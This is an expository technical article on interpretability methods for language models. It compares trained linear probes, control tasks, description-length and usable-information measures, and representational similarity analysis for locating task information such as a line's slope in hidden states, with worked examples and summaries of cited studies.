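# Similarity-based methods and linear probes for locating task information in language models

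## Task information and hidden states

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes which text is likely to come next. It does this in dozens of layers of arithmetic, each of which produces long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what such networks compute internally, want to know which layer's numbers hold the information for a particular task, at which word of the prompt, and in what form. Suppose a prompt lists a few points on a straight line and asks for another point on it. A model that answers well has presumably computed something equivalent to the slope, so the slope should be recoverable from the numbers in at least one layer.

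Researchers can look for information about a line's slope in a layer's hidden state by training a linear probe, a small linear classifier or regression, to predict the slope from that hidden state. They can also compare the hidden states for many prompts, without training a probe, and check whether prompts about equally steep lines produce similar ones. The two methods sometimes produce different results for the same layer, partly because a layer can hold information in several senses, and a method that detects one may miss another.

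### From prompt to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector per token. Each of these output vectors is a hidden state, and each number in it is a unit. A 50-token prompt in a large model with 80 layers therefore produces 4,000 hidden states, each with several thousand units.

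Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions in the text and adds in a weighted mixture of their vectors. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with the word "bat", whose vector might start with features of both animals and sport and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

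Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in equations. Write h_ℓ for the hidden states after layer ℓ, and h_0 for the vectors that enter the first layer. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

and substituting each layer into the next gives

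h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_(k=1…ℓ) [ Attn_k(h_(k−1)) + MLP_k(h′_k) ].

This running sum is the residual stream. Whatever layer 5 adds is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a component in between adds a term that cancels it, so finding the slope at layer 30 does not show that layer 30 computed it. Token position limits where the slope can be found more strictly than layer does. Two points determine a line, so in a left-to-right model no hidden state before the second point can contain the slope, at any layer.

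### One vector per prompt

Researchers usually pick one layer and reduce each prompt's hidden states to a single vector, in one of three common ways. Last-token pooling keeps only the hidden state at the final token. In a left-to-right model, only this position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model computes the next token from it. Mean pooling averages each unit over all tokens. Max pooling keeps each unit's largest value across all tokens. For example, if a three-token prompt has hidden states (1, 0), (0, 4) and (2, −1) in a layer with two units, the last-token vector is (2, −1), the mean is (1, 1) and the maximum is (2, 4).

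Neither of the pooled vectors in this example occurs anywhere in the model, and neither preserves which token contributed what, so pooling can't identify the token positions that hold task information. Pooling can also introduce information. For example, max-pooled vectors tend to reflect the length of the prompt, because adding tokens can raise a maximum but never lower it.

In *Decoding In-Context Learning*, Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023) tried both kinds of pooling on Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B, two openly available models of that year. The line example comes from their prompts, each of which gave between two and eight points on a line and the x-coordinate of a further point. The model had to supply the missing y. They used 256 prompts, built on 16 lines with eight different slopes. The main trends held under both kinds of pooling, but hidden-state similarities generally matched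 the slopes less well with mean pooling, so anyone comparing such scores across papers needs to check which pooling each paper used.

Stacking the vectors gives a matrix X with one row per prompt and one column per unit. A column of labels, z, holds each prompt's value of the task variable, which is the quantity a model must represent to do the task, here the slope. Anything else that varies across the prompts and affects the hidden states, such as length or wording, is a nuisance variable. The researcher decides which variables are which. For example, a model also needs the line's height to complete the line, but height is a nuisance variable in an analysis that labels prompts by slope alone.

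Neuroscientists arrange their data in the same way. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) starts from a matrix with a row for each experimental condition, such as a picture on a screen, and a column for each measurement channel, such as a neuron. Methods that take such a matrix as input work on either kind of data, which is why so many have been adopted by one field from the other.

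### Four senses of "holding" information

The weakest claim is that information about the task variable z is present in the hidden states in some form. In information theory, this means that knowing the hidden state changes the probabilities of z's values. Information that is present may still be hard to extract. A telephone directory sorted by surname contains the owner of every number in it, but finding the owner of a given number could require reading the whole book.

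The presence of information in a hidden state is little evidence of what a network has achieved. Alain and Bengio (2016) explain why in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. When each stage of a computation depends only on the stage before it, no later stage can contain more information about the input than an earlier one. A network that recognises lions in photographs therefore adds no information about lions between the pixels and its verdict. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion beside a dump of its raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to react. In a transformer, this limit applies to all the token positions of a layer taken together. The information at a single position can grow with depth, because attention brings it in from other positions.

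Accessibility is the stronger claim that a readout of a stated kind can recover the task variable. A phone directory sorted by number has the same contents as one sorted by surname, but it lets anyone find the owner of a number in seconds. The readout is usually linear, which means it multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds up the results, and either compares the total with a threshold or uses it as the estimate. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen defend this choice for brains by arguing that a single neuron could plausibly compute such a weighted sum of its inputs. A similar argument applies to transformers, where attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the normalised hidden state by a matrix of weights.

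Alain and Bengio measured how easily linear probes could identify the object in a picture at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes failed on 94% of test images after the first block of layers and on 31% after the last. Some of that improvement comes from the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, which left 256 numbers at the first block and 2,048 at the last. Depth can also help without any learning. In a small network for handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before training began.

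A task variable is prominent if it accounts for a large share of the distances between hidden states. A variable can be easy to read from the hidden states when a researcher looks for it and still account for little of the distance between them. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a table of distances as a summary of the distinctions that a representation emphasises or plays down. Prominence depends on the set of prompts as well as on the model. If a researcher holds wording and length constant, the task variable accounts for more of the remaining distance.

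Lampinen (2025) argues in *Representation biases* that a feature's prominence in a network's hidden states is not a reliable measure of its importance, because trained networks may represent simple, linear features more strongly and more consistently than highly nonlinear ones. The evidence comes from experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) that trained networks to compute several features of the same input. A network may therefore depend on a feature that barely affects the distances between its hidden states.

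Finally, a model uses information if its output depends on it. A thermometer on the wall shows the temperature of a room, but the boiler may run on a timer. Warming the thermometer by hand would show whether the boiler responds to it. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen say that calling a pattern of brain activity a representation implies that later neurons use it, and that this can be tested by manipulating the activity and studying the effect on behaviour. Analysing X and z alone cannot show whether a language model uses the information, so testing this requires changing the hidden state and observing the output.

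### A layer with two units

A small example illustrates the difference between these senses. In it, a layer has two units, and the hidden states of a large set of prompts fall into four tight clusters of equal size at (a, b), (a, −b), (−a, b) and (−a, −b), where a = 3 and b = 1. The first unit encodes a nuisance variable, such as whether the prompt is long (+a) or short (−a), and the second encodes the task variable, whether the line is steep (+b) or shallow (−b).

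The slope is accessible because a readout with weight 0 on the first unit and 1 on the second separates steep from shallow without error. It would still do so if b were much smaller, as long as the clusters were tight compared with b.

The slope is not prominent. Two prompts that differ only in slope lie 2b = 2 apart, while two that differ only in length lie 2a = 6 apart. In squared distance, averaged over all pairs of prompts, the second unit contributes 2b² and the first 2a², so the share that belongs to the slope is

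b² / (a² + b²) = 1/10.

Distances between hidden states in this layer mostly reflect prompt length. The hidden state for a long prompt about a steep line is much closer to those for long prompts about shallow lines than to those for short prompts about steep lines.

Information can be present in a hidden state without being linearly accessible. Suppose the label z instead records whether the two units have the same sign, so that long-and-steep and short-and-shallow prompts are in one class and the rest are in the other. A prompt's position determines its class, so the information is fully present, but no weighted sum with a threshold can recover it. To see why, suppose a linear readout assigns each point the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c. The scores of (a, b) and (−a, −b) add up to 2c, as do those of (a, −b) and (−a, b). To separate the classes, one pair would need two positive scores and the other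 two negative scores, which is impossible when both sums are equal.

Whether the model uses information in a layer depends on the computation after that layer. If every later weight on the second unit is zero, the slope does not affect the output, even though it is present and accessible.

### Origins in neuroscience and image recognition

The comparison of whole patterns goes back to brain imaging. In *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures. They split each person's data into even-numbered and odd-numbered scanner runs. To test whether the brain responded differently to chairs and shoes, they correlated the chair pattern from the even runs with the chair and shoe patterns from the odd runs. The comparison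 counted as correct if the two chair patterns correlated more strongly with each other. Without training a classifier, they got 96% of such comparisons right, where guessing would give 50%, and still got 94% right after removing the spots that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared. Haxby (2012) traces the field of multivariate pattern analysis to this paper in a later memoir, *Multivariate pattern analysis of fMRI*.

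Correlating patterns directly works only within one brain or one network, because both patterns must have the same channels. Nobody can say which unit of a computer model corresponds to which location in a brain scan. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini avoided this problem in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) by computing a table of the dissimilarity between every pair of stimuli for each system separately, then comparing the tables. Both tables have one row and one column per stimulus, regardless of how many units or neurons each system has. A researcher can also replace the second system with a hypothesis. Yousefi and colleagues built a hypothesis matrix with a 1 for every pair of prompts with the same slope and a 0 for every other pair, and correlated it with the similarities among hidden states.

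Neuroscientists had long fitted linear decoders to recordings of neurons, and according to Barez and colleagues, a series of papers from 2015 onwards applied classifiers to the internal activations of language networks to test whether a layer encoded properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. Alain and Bengio applied classifiers to every layer of image networks, called them "probes", and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Training a probe adjusts the probe's own parameters and leaves the network unchanged.

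### Two meanings of "non-parametric"

Yousefi and colleagues call representational similarity analysis "parameter-free", in contrast to probes. They mean that the method fits no readout weights to the labels, and "non-parametric" has that meaning here. Statisticians use "non-parametric" for a different property, and a method can have either property without the other. In the statistical sense, a non-parametric method assumes no fixed functional form, so the relation it finds can become more complex as data accumulate.

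| Method | Fits readout weights to the labels? | Assumes a fixed form? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes, a weighted sum of units |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel (a classifier with curved boundaries) | Yes | No |
| Similarity analysis with cosine similarity and an ordinary correlation | No | Yes, similarities that rise in a straight line with the hypothesis |
| Nearest neighbours (a prompt gets the label of the most similar prompts) | No | No |

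A method without fitted weights still depends on labels. The slopes determine every entry of the hypothesis matrix, and a nearest-neighbour decoder needs labelled neighbours to make predictions. The researcher must also choose the layer, pooling and similarity measure. The choice of measure has a large effect in the two-unit layer, where dividing each unit by its standard deviation before measuring distances would raise the slope's share from a tenth to a half.

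## What a trained linear probe measures

To find out which layers hold the slope of a line, a researcher can run the model on a few hundred prompts, save one vector per prompt at each layer, and label each vector with the slope. At each layer, the researcher fits a linear probe to the vectors from some of the prompts and scores it on the rest. This gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

### Fitting the weights

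For a task variable with numerical values, a common choice is ridge regression. After subtracting the training average from each column of X and from the labels z, it finds the weights w that minimise

‖Xw − z‖² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error on the training prompts. The second is a penalty on large weights, with a strength λ that the researcher sets. The minimum has an exact formula,

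w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀz,

where I is the identity matrix. Xᵀz measures how strongly each unit varies with the label, and the inverse corrects for overlap between units, so that two units with the same signal don't count twice. For categories such as steep and shallow, most researchers use logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability and looks for the weights that make the training labels most probable. It has no exact formula, so a computer approaches the best weights step by step. In both cases the researcher should choose λ using training prompts only, because picking the value that does best on the test set inflates the score.

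In the two-unit layer, the first unit encodes prompt length as ±a and the second encodes slope as ±b. Label steep prompts +1 and shallow ones −1, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each unit. With a large number n of prompts, XᵀX/n approaches a diagonal matrix with entries a² + s² and b² + s², and Xᵀz/n approaches (0, b), because length has nothing to do with slope in this layer. The formula then gives

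w = (0, b / (b² + s² + λ/n)).

All the probe's weight is on the second unit, which encodes slope. The penalty shrinks this weight but can't change its sign, so the probe classifies a prompt as steep whenever that unit is positive. For a steep prompt, the unit's value is b plus noise, which is negative with probability Φ(−b/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy is therefore Φ(b/s), or 97.7% for b = 1 and s = 0.5, and no readout can do better.

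This result does not depend on the length signal a. Raising a from 3 to 30 cuts the slope's share of the squared distances between clusters from a tenth to about a thousandth, but the accuracy stays at 97.7%. A probe's score therefore measures accessibility regardless of prominence. The exception is a probe trained with a strong penalty in a layer with many units. The penalty suppresses low-variance directions more than high-variance ones, so the probe can miss a faint variable.

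The result also depends on length and slope being unrelated. Suppose instead that 90% of steep prompts are long and 90% of shallow ones are short. With no penalty and a = 3, the weights on the two units are in the ratio 0.6 to 3.49, so the probe partly relies on length. Its accuracy rises to 98.2% overall but drops to 83% on the tenth of prompts where length and slope disagree. The half-point overall gain comes from length, a nuisance variable, even though slope is no easier to read than before, and a test set with the same correlation would not reveal this.

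### More units than prompts

In a layer with 4,096 units, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, including a constant term. Fitting 4,097 prompts exactly means solving 4,097 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. If the points are in general position, which roughly means that they have no accidental alignments, a solution exists for every possible labelling. The probe can then reach 100% training accuracy whether the labels are the true slopes or coin flips, so its training accuracy is no evidence that the layer encodes the slopes. Most studies have far fewer prompts than this, including Yousefi and colleagues, who had 256.

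Accuracy on held-out prompts is informative, but how much it shows depends on how the researcher splits the data. Yousefi and colleagues had an average of 16 prompts per line. A random split would put prompts about the same line in both the training and test sets, so a probe could score well by identifying the line and outputting its slope from training. Testing only on lines absent from training prevents this, but it leaves little to train on, since each slope had only two lines on average.

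Small test sets also add noise. A test set of a fifth of 256 prompts has only 51 prompts, so if a probe's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points. A gap of two or three points between neighbouring layers could easily be due to chance.

### Accuracy compared with what?

Barez and colleagues report that studies training probes on language networks were most common between 2016 and 2019. Later criticism was mostly about how to interpret the results. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. He found that papers took good scores as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms. Some papers compared the score with the result of always guessing the most common label, and others with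 a probe on an untrained network or with human performance.

Belinkov also describes an experiment that he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' representations. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the property. It may not even be good evidence about the representation, since a probe with enough capacity could have learned the probing task by itself.

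### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise. Their probes assigned each word in English sentences to one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that label. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word and recall the label it memorised in training. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

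They tested linear probes and small neural networks on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates the spread of transformers. On its first layer they found:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
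| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and could memorise far more, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. For a network with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

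Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it to guess the part of speech. This resembles the correlation between length and slope above, but choosing better prompts can't remove it, because a word's identity really is correlated with its part of speech.

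Control tasks suit properties of words, as Belinkov points out, and it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. A control for the slope task could assign each line a random slope and use it in every prompt about that line. But a probe can predict these slopes better than chance only for lines in its training set. If the test set contains only new lines, control accuracy is at chance for every probe, so subtracting it from accuracy on the real task gives no new information.

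A second objection is to the assumption that hidden states can't encode random labels, which would mean that accuracy on the control task comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gives the language model the probing question as a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The objection seems right to me in substance, because a label assigned at random to each word is still determined by the word's identity, which hidden states do encode.

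Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to their data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model (patching) would succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On the scale used, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

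*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on labels shuffled between inputs, a whole sequence at a time. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, these probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%. This control is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to a new input.

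### Description length

A probe may reach the same accuracy on two tasks but need far more data or far more weights for one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.03 bits at p = 0.977. The receiver starts without a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for the probe.

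Their online code does this indirectly. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_(i=1…S−1) log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1), given their hidden states),

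where p_i is the probe after training on the first t_i labels. If a few examples are enough to learn the variable, most blocks are cheap and L is small. A second method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly and removes units that the probe doesn't need.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe of two hidden layers. On the word vectors that enter ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 96.3% for the random labels and 93.7% for the real ones. The description length under the variational code was 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for them in none. Description length also varied less with the random seed. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second with one seed and lower accuracy with another,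 but their description lengths stayed well apart, at 85 and 103 kilobits in the main run.

The 267 kilobits are still about 19 times fewer than the random labels would take without a probe. That supports the objection in *Probing via Prompting*, since compression on this scale requires hidden states that identify words. Belinkov notes that description length, like accuracy, depends on the probe and the dataset as well as the model. He also reports an argument by Pimentel and colleagues against limiting the complexity of probes at all. They say that the best way to estimate how much information a hidden state contains is to use the most complex probe, because it comes closest to extracting everything. This is correct for measuring whether information is present, but a researcher interested in how accessible it is has a reason to penalise complexity. Belinkov cites one finding that supports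 doing so. Lovering and colleagues found that the model's predictions were more likely to follow properties with short codes.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the choice of probe into part of the definition. Let V be the set of predictors that an observer may use. The uncertainty that remains about z after seeing the hidden state h is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve,

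H_V(z | h) = min_(f in V) E[−log f(z | h)],

and the usable information is the reduction in loss compared with the best prediction made without h,

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h).

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity is Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of presence. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a suitable fixed size, it equals R² times the variance of z, where R² is the fraction of that variance that linear regression explains. In the two-unit layer, R² is b²/(b² + s²), which is 0.8 for b = 1 and s = 0.5 and again does not depend on a.

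Under this definition, the hidden state has zero usable information for linear predictors about whether the two units have the same sign, even though without noise it contains one full bit about that label. If a later MLP computed a new unit that was positive whenever the signs matched, the linear usable information would rise to its maximum. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which tells readers much that is new unless they have unlimited computing power. They describe it as a violation of the data processing inequality, the rule that processing can't add information. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully states that the rule still holds, because processing only makes existing information more usable.

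Xu and colleagues also prove that usable information can be estimated from samples, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The guarantee is loose at the scale of many probing studies. For 256 prompts, hidden states of norm at most 4 and labels of ±1, their bound for linear predictors allows an error of about 10 at 95% confidence, although the usable information can't exceed 0.5. A larger problem is that the theory gives no way to choose V. A richer V can extract more information but overfits more easily, so choosing it raises the old disagreement about how complex a probe should be.

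### When a linear probe fails

A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, use the fact that a probe's average loss on held-out data gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(h; z) ≥ H(z) − (average held-out loss),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z before seeing h. A probe that does no better than guessing gives a bound of zero, which is compatible with any amount of information. The variable might have a nonlinear form, as in the same-sign example. The researcher might also have used too few prompts, too strong a penalty or the wrong token position.

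The benefit of using a nonlinear probe varies. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%, and a network with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. The network's selectivity was only 1.9, compared with 6.6 for the bilinear probe, so some of its higher accuracy may come from memorisation. Stańczak and colleagues found only modest gains from nonlinear probes on a multilingual version of BERT, a transformer from 2018. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, the nonlinear probe scored 52.5%, lower than the linear probe's 56.0%.

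A linear probe can miss information that a vector contains. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to repeat six tokens in reverse order. An encoder compresses the sequence into a single vector, and a decoder produces the output from that vector. One type of network, a GRU, made no errors on the test set, so its vector must have contained all six tokens. Yet a linear probe for the first token was only 58.7% accurate. That is far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 tokens, but anyone who took the score as a measure of whether the token was present would wrongly conclude that the network had often lost it.

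### Probes constructed from a theory

Zhang and McCoy also built linear probes without training them as probes. They started from a theory of how a vector could store a structure, the tensor product representation. Each item, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. Multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r gives a table, f rᵀ, that binds the item to its position, and adding the tables for all the positions gives a table E for the whole sequence. The hypothesis is that a hidden state is approximately a linear transformation of E,

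h ≈ W vec(E) + c,

where vec(E) is the table written out as one long vector. They fitted W, c and the filler and role vectors so that this formula reproduced the network's hidden states.

A probe for position j then follows in three steps. The first undoes W with a regularised inverse, W⁺ = (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹Wᵀ, which has the same form as the ridge solution. The second multiplies the recovered table by a vector u_j, chosen so that its dot product with role j is 1 and with every other role is 0. Only the filler in position j survives:

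E u_j = Σ_i f_i (r_i · u_j) = f_j.

The third step compares the result with each known filler's vector and picks the filler with the largest dot product. All three steps are linear, so together they form an ordinary linear probe with weights F(u_jᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺. The rows of F are the filler vectors, and u_jᵀ ⊗ I applies the second step to the written-out table.

They compared these probes with trained ones on recurrent networks and on models that turn sentences into vectors. The sentences all had the form "the linguist will see the student". Some of the results were:

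| Model and target | Trained probe (%) | Constructed probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, reversing, first token | 100.00 | 98.66 |
| GRU, reversing, first token | 58.70 | 57.34 |
| LSTM, copying, fifth token | 85.14 | 71.68 |
| LSTM, reversing, first token | 65.86 | 75.62 |
| ModernBERT, subject of the sentence | 99.26 | 89.61 |
| EmbeddingGemma, subject of the sentence | 99.83 | 100.00 |

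The constructed probes mostly did well where the trained ones did, and did poorly at similar positions. Since the constructed probes for all positions share one set of filler vectors, this suggests that the networks encode a token in a related way wherever it occurs, which separately trained probes could not have shown. The agreement is weaker in some rows, and the tests used sequences and sentences with a fixed structure that Zhang and McCoy knew in advance.

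Constructed probes also need labels. Fitting the formula required the identity and position of every token in the training data, and Zhang and McCoy chose λ by comparing recovered tables with the correct ones. But constructed probes don't require training a separate readout for each question.

For the LSTM on reversed sequences, the constructed readout was almost ten points more accurate than the trained one, although both are linear and use the same hidden states. Training failed to find the better readout, so a trained probe's score can understate even the information that is linearly accessible.

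## What representational similarity analysis measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the same hidden states and labels as a linear probe. It scores a layer by correlating the distances between the prompts' hidden states with the distances the researcher would expect if those states reflected only the task variable.

### From prompts to a score

The prompts should vary the task variable independently of known nuisance variables. For the line task, this means writing as many long prompts about steep lines as about shallow ones. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, a study of brain responses to simple images, used 256 images that varied in contrast, colour, orientation and fineness of pattern. These were balanced so well that the expected distances for different features were almost uncorrelated, with correlations of −0.007 or −0.008.

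The researcher then runs the model on all the prompts and computes a distance for every pair. The squared Euclidean distance between prompts i and j is

d_ij = ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where h_i is the hidden state for prompt i. Other common choices are 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and 1 minus their correlation across units. N prompts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the 256 prompts of Yousefi and colleagues give 32,640 distances per layer. RSA doesn't always avoid training, however. The study of simple images measured the distance between two images by how well a decoder could tell the brain responses to them apart.

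The hypothesis matrix contains an expected distance for each of these pairs. In the simplest version, pairs with the same slope get a 0 and pairs with different slopes get a 1. Yousefi and colleagues used the opposite values because they worked with similarities. Switching both matrices from similarities to distances doesn't change the correlation.

A graded hypothesis matrix might instead contain the difference between the two slopes, so that slopes of 1 and 2 should be closer together than slopes of 1 and 8. In the study of simple images, the expected distance was 1 between neighbouring contrast levels and 3 between the highest and lowest. Orientation needed a different rule because it wraps round, so a pattern at 22.5 degrees is one step from both 67.5 and 157.5 degrees.

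Finally, the researcher lists the entries above the diagonal of each matrix in the same order and correlates the two lists. The entries below the diagonal repeat those above it. The diagonal contains each prompt's distance to itself, which is always zero in both matrices, so including the diagonal would tend to inflate the score.

Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because a hypothesis often predicts only which distances should be larger. The choice of rank correlation matters when the hypothesis gives many pairs the same expected distance. In one of their simulations, two coarse category hypotheses scored significantly higher on Spearman's rank correlation than the true distances did. They recommend Kendall's τ_A for such cases. It compares every pair of entries, counts the pairs that have the same order in both matrices, subtracts those that have opposite orders, and divides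 by the total number of pairs. Ties add nothing to the count, so a hypothesis with equal numbers of zeros and ones can't score much above 0.5 even if it fits perfectly.

### Testing the score by permuting prompts

The 32,640 distances are not independent, because they come from only 256 hidden states. If one prompt has an unusual hidden state, all 255 of its distances to other prompts will be unusual. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of brain activity in sighted and blind people, gives this dependence as its reason for not using a standard significance test.

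Treating the pairs as independent can produce many false positives. Suppose a layer has a single unit, its values and the slopes are normally distributed and unrelated to each other, and both matrices contain squared differences. With 256 prompts, the correlation between the matrices varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.031. The usual formula, which treats the 32,640 pairs as independent, gives 0.0055. A test using that figure would find a false effect about 70% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

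A permutation test avoids assuming that the matrix entries are independent. It shuffles the slopes among the prompts, rebuilds the hypothesis matrix and computes the score again. This moves whole rows of the hypothesis matrix, together with the matching columns. After the shuffle, a prompt with an unusual hidden state is still far from all the others, and a prompt with an extreme slope still has large expected distances. Only the pairing of hidden states with slopes is random. Shuffling the 32,640 entries one by one would break up the rows and treat the entries as independent again.

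Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high the score can get by chance. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* used 1,000 shuffles and counted a correlation as significant if it was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. If k of M shuffles score at least as high as the real data, a common estimate of the p-value is (k + 1)/(M + 1), so 1,000 shuffles can't give a value below about 0.001. The number of prompts also limits how low the p-value can go. Nili and colleagues note that six stimuli have only 720 possible orders, and their software requires at least 20 stimuli for this test.

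What to shuffle depends on how the researcher made the prompts. In the data of Yousefi and colleagues, many prompts described the same line. Suppose a layer encodes which line a prompt is about, but gives two lines with the same slope unrelated hidden states. Prompts about the same line then have similar hidden states and the same slope, so the layer gets a positive RSA score. This score would look significant if the researcher shuffled slopes among individual prompts, but not if they shuffled slopes among whole lines, because prompts about the same line would then still share a slope after every shuffle. If each of eight slopes belongs to two of the 16 lines, there are just over two million ways to pair the lines, more than enough for a test.

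A permutation test can't show that one hypothesis or layer scores higher than another. It simulates the case where the hidden states are unrelated to the hypothesis, but a comparison requires simulating the case where both scores are equally high. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) uses a bootstrap for comparisons, which draws a new set of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between the scores. Because some prompts appear more than once, the method leaves out the distances between copies of the same prompt. The spread of the differences over many draws estimates how much the result would change with new prompts.

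### The score in the two-unit layer

For each pair of prompts in the two-unit layer, let S be 1 if their slopes differ and 0 otherwise, and let L be 1 if their lengths differ and 0 otherwise. S is the hypothesis matrix for the task. A difference in slope moves the second unit by 2b, and a difference in length moves the first by 2a, so without noise

d = 4b²S + 4a²L.

With many prompts in each of the four clusters, half of the pairs differ in slope and half differ in length, and the two are unrelated. S and L therefore both have a variance of 1/4. The covariance of d with S is 4b² × 1/4 = b², and the variance of d is (16a⁴ + 16b⁴)/4 = 4(a⁴ + b⁴). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the score:

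r = b² / ( ½ × 2√(a⁴ + b⁴) ) = b² / √(a⁴ + b⁴).

Kernel alignment, a measure from machine learning, gives the same value here. The table shows the result for three layers, along with the accuracy of the best linear probe. The noisy columns show results after adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to each unit.

| a (length) | b (slope) | RSA score, no noise | RSA score, noise | Probe accuracy, no noise | Probe accuracy, noise |
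|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 100% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 100% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 100% | over 99.9% |

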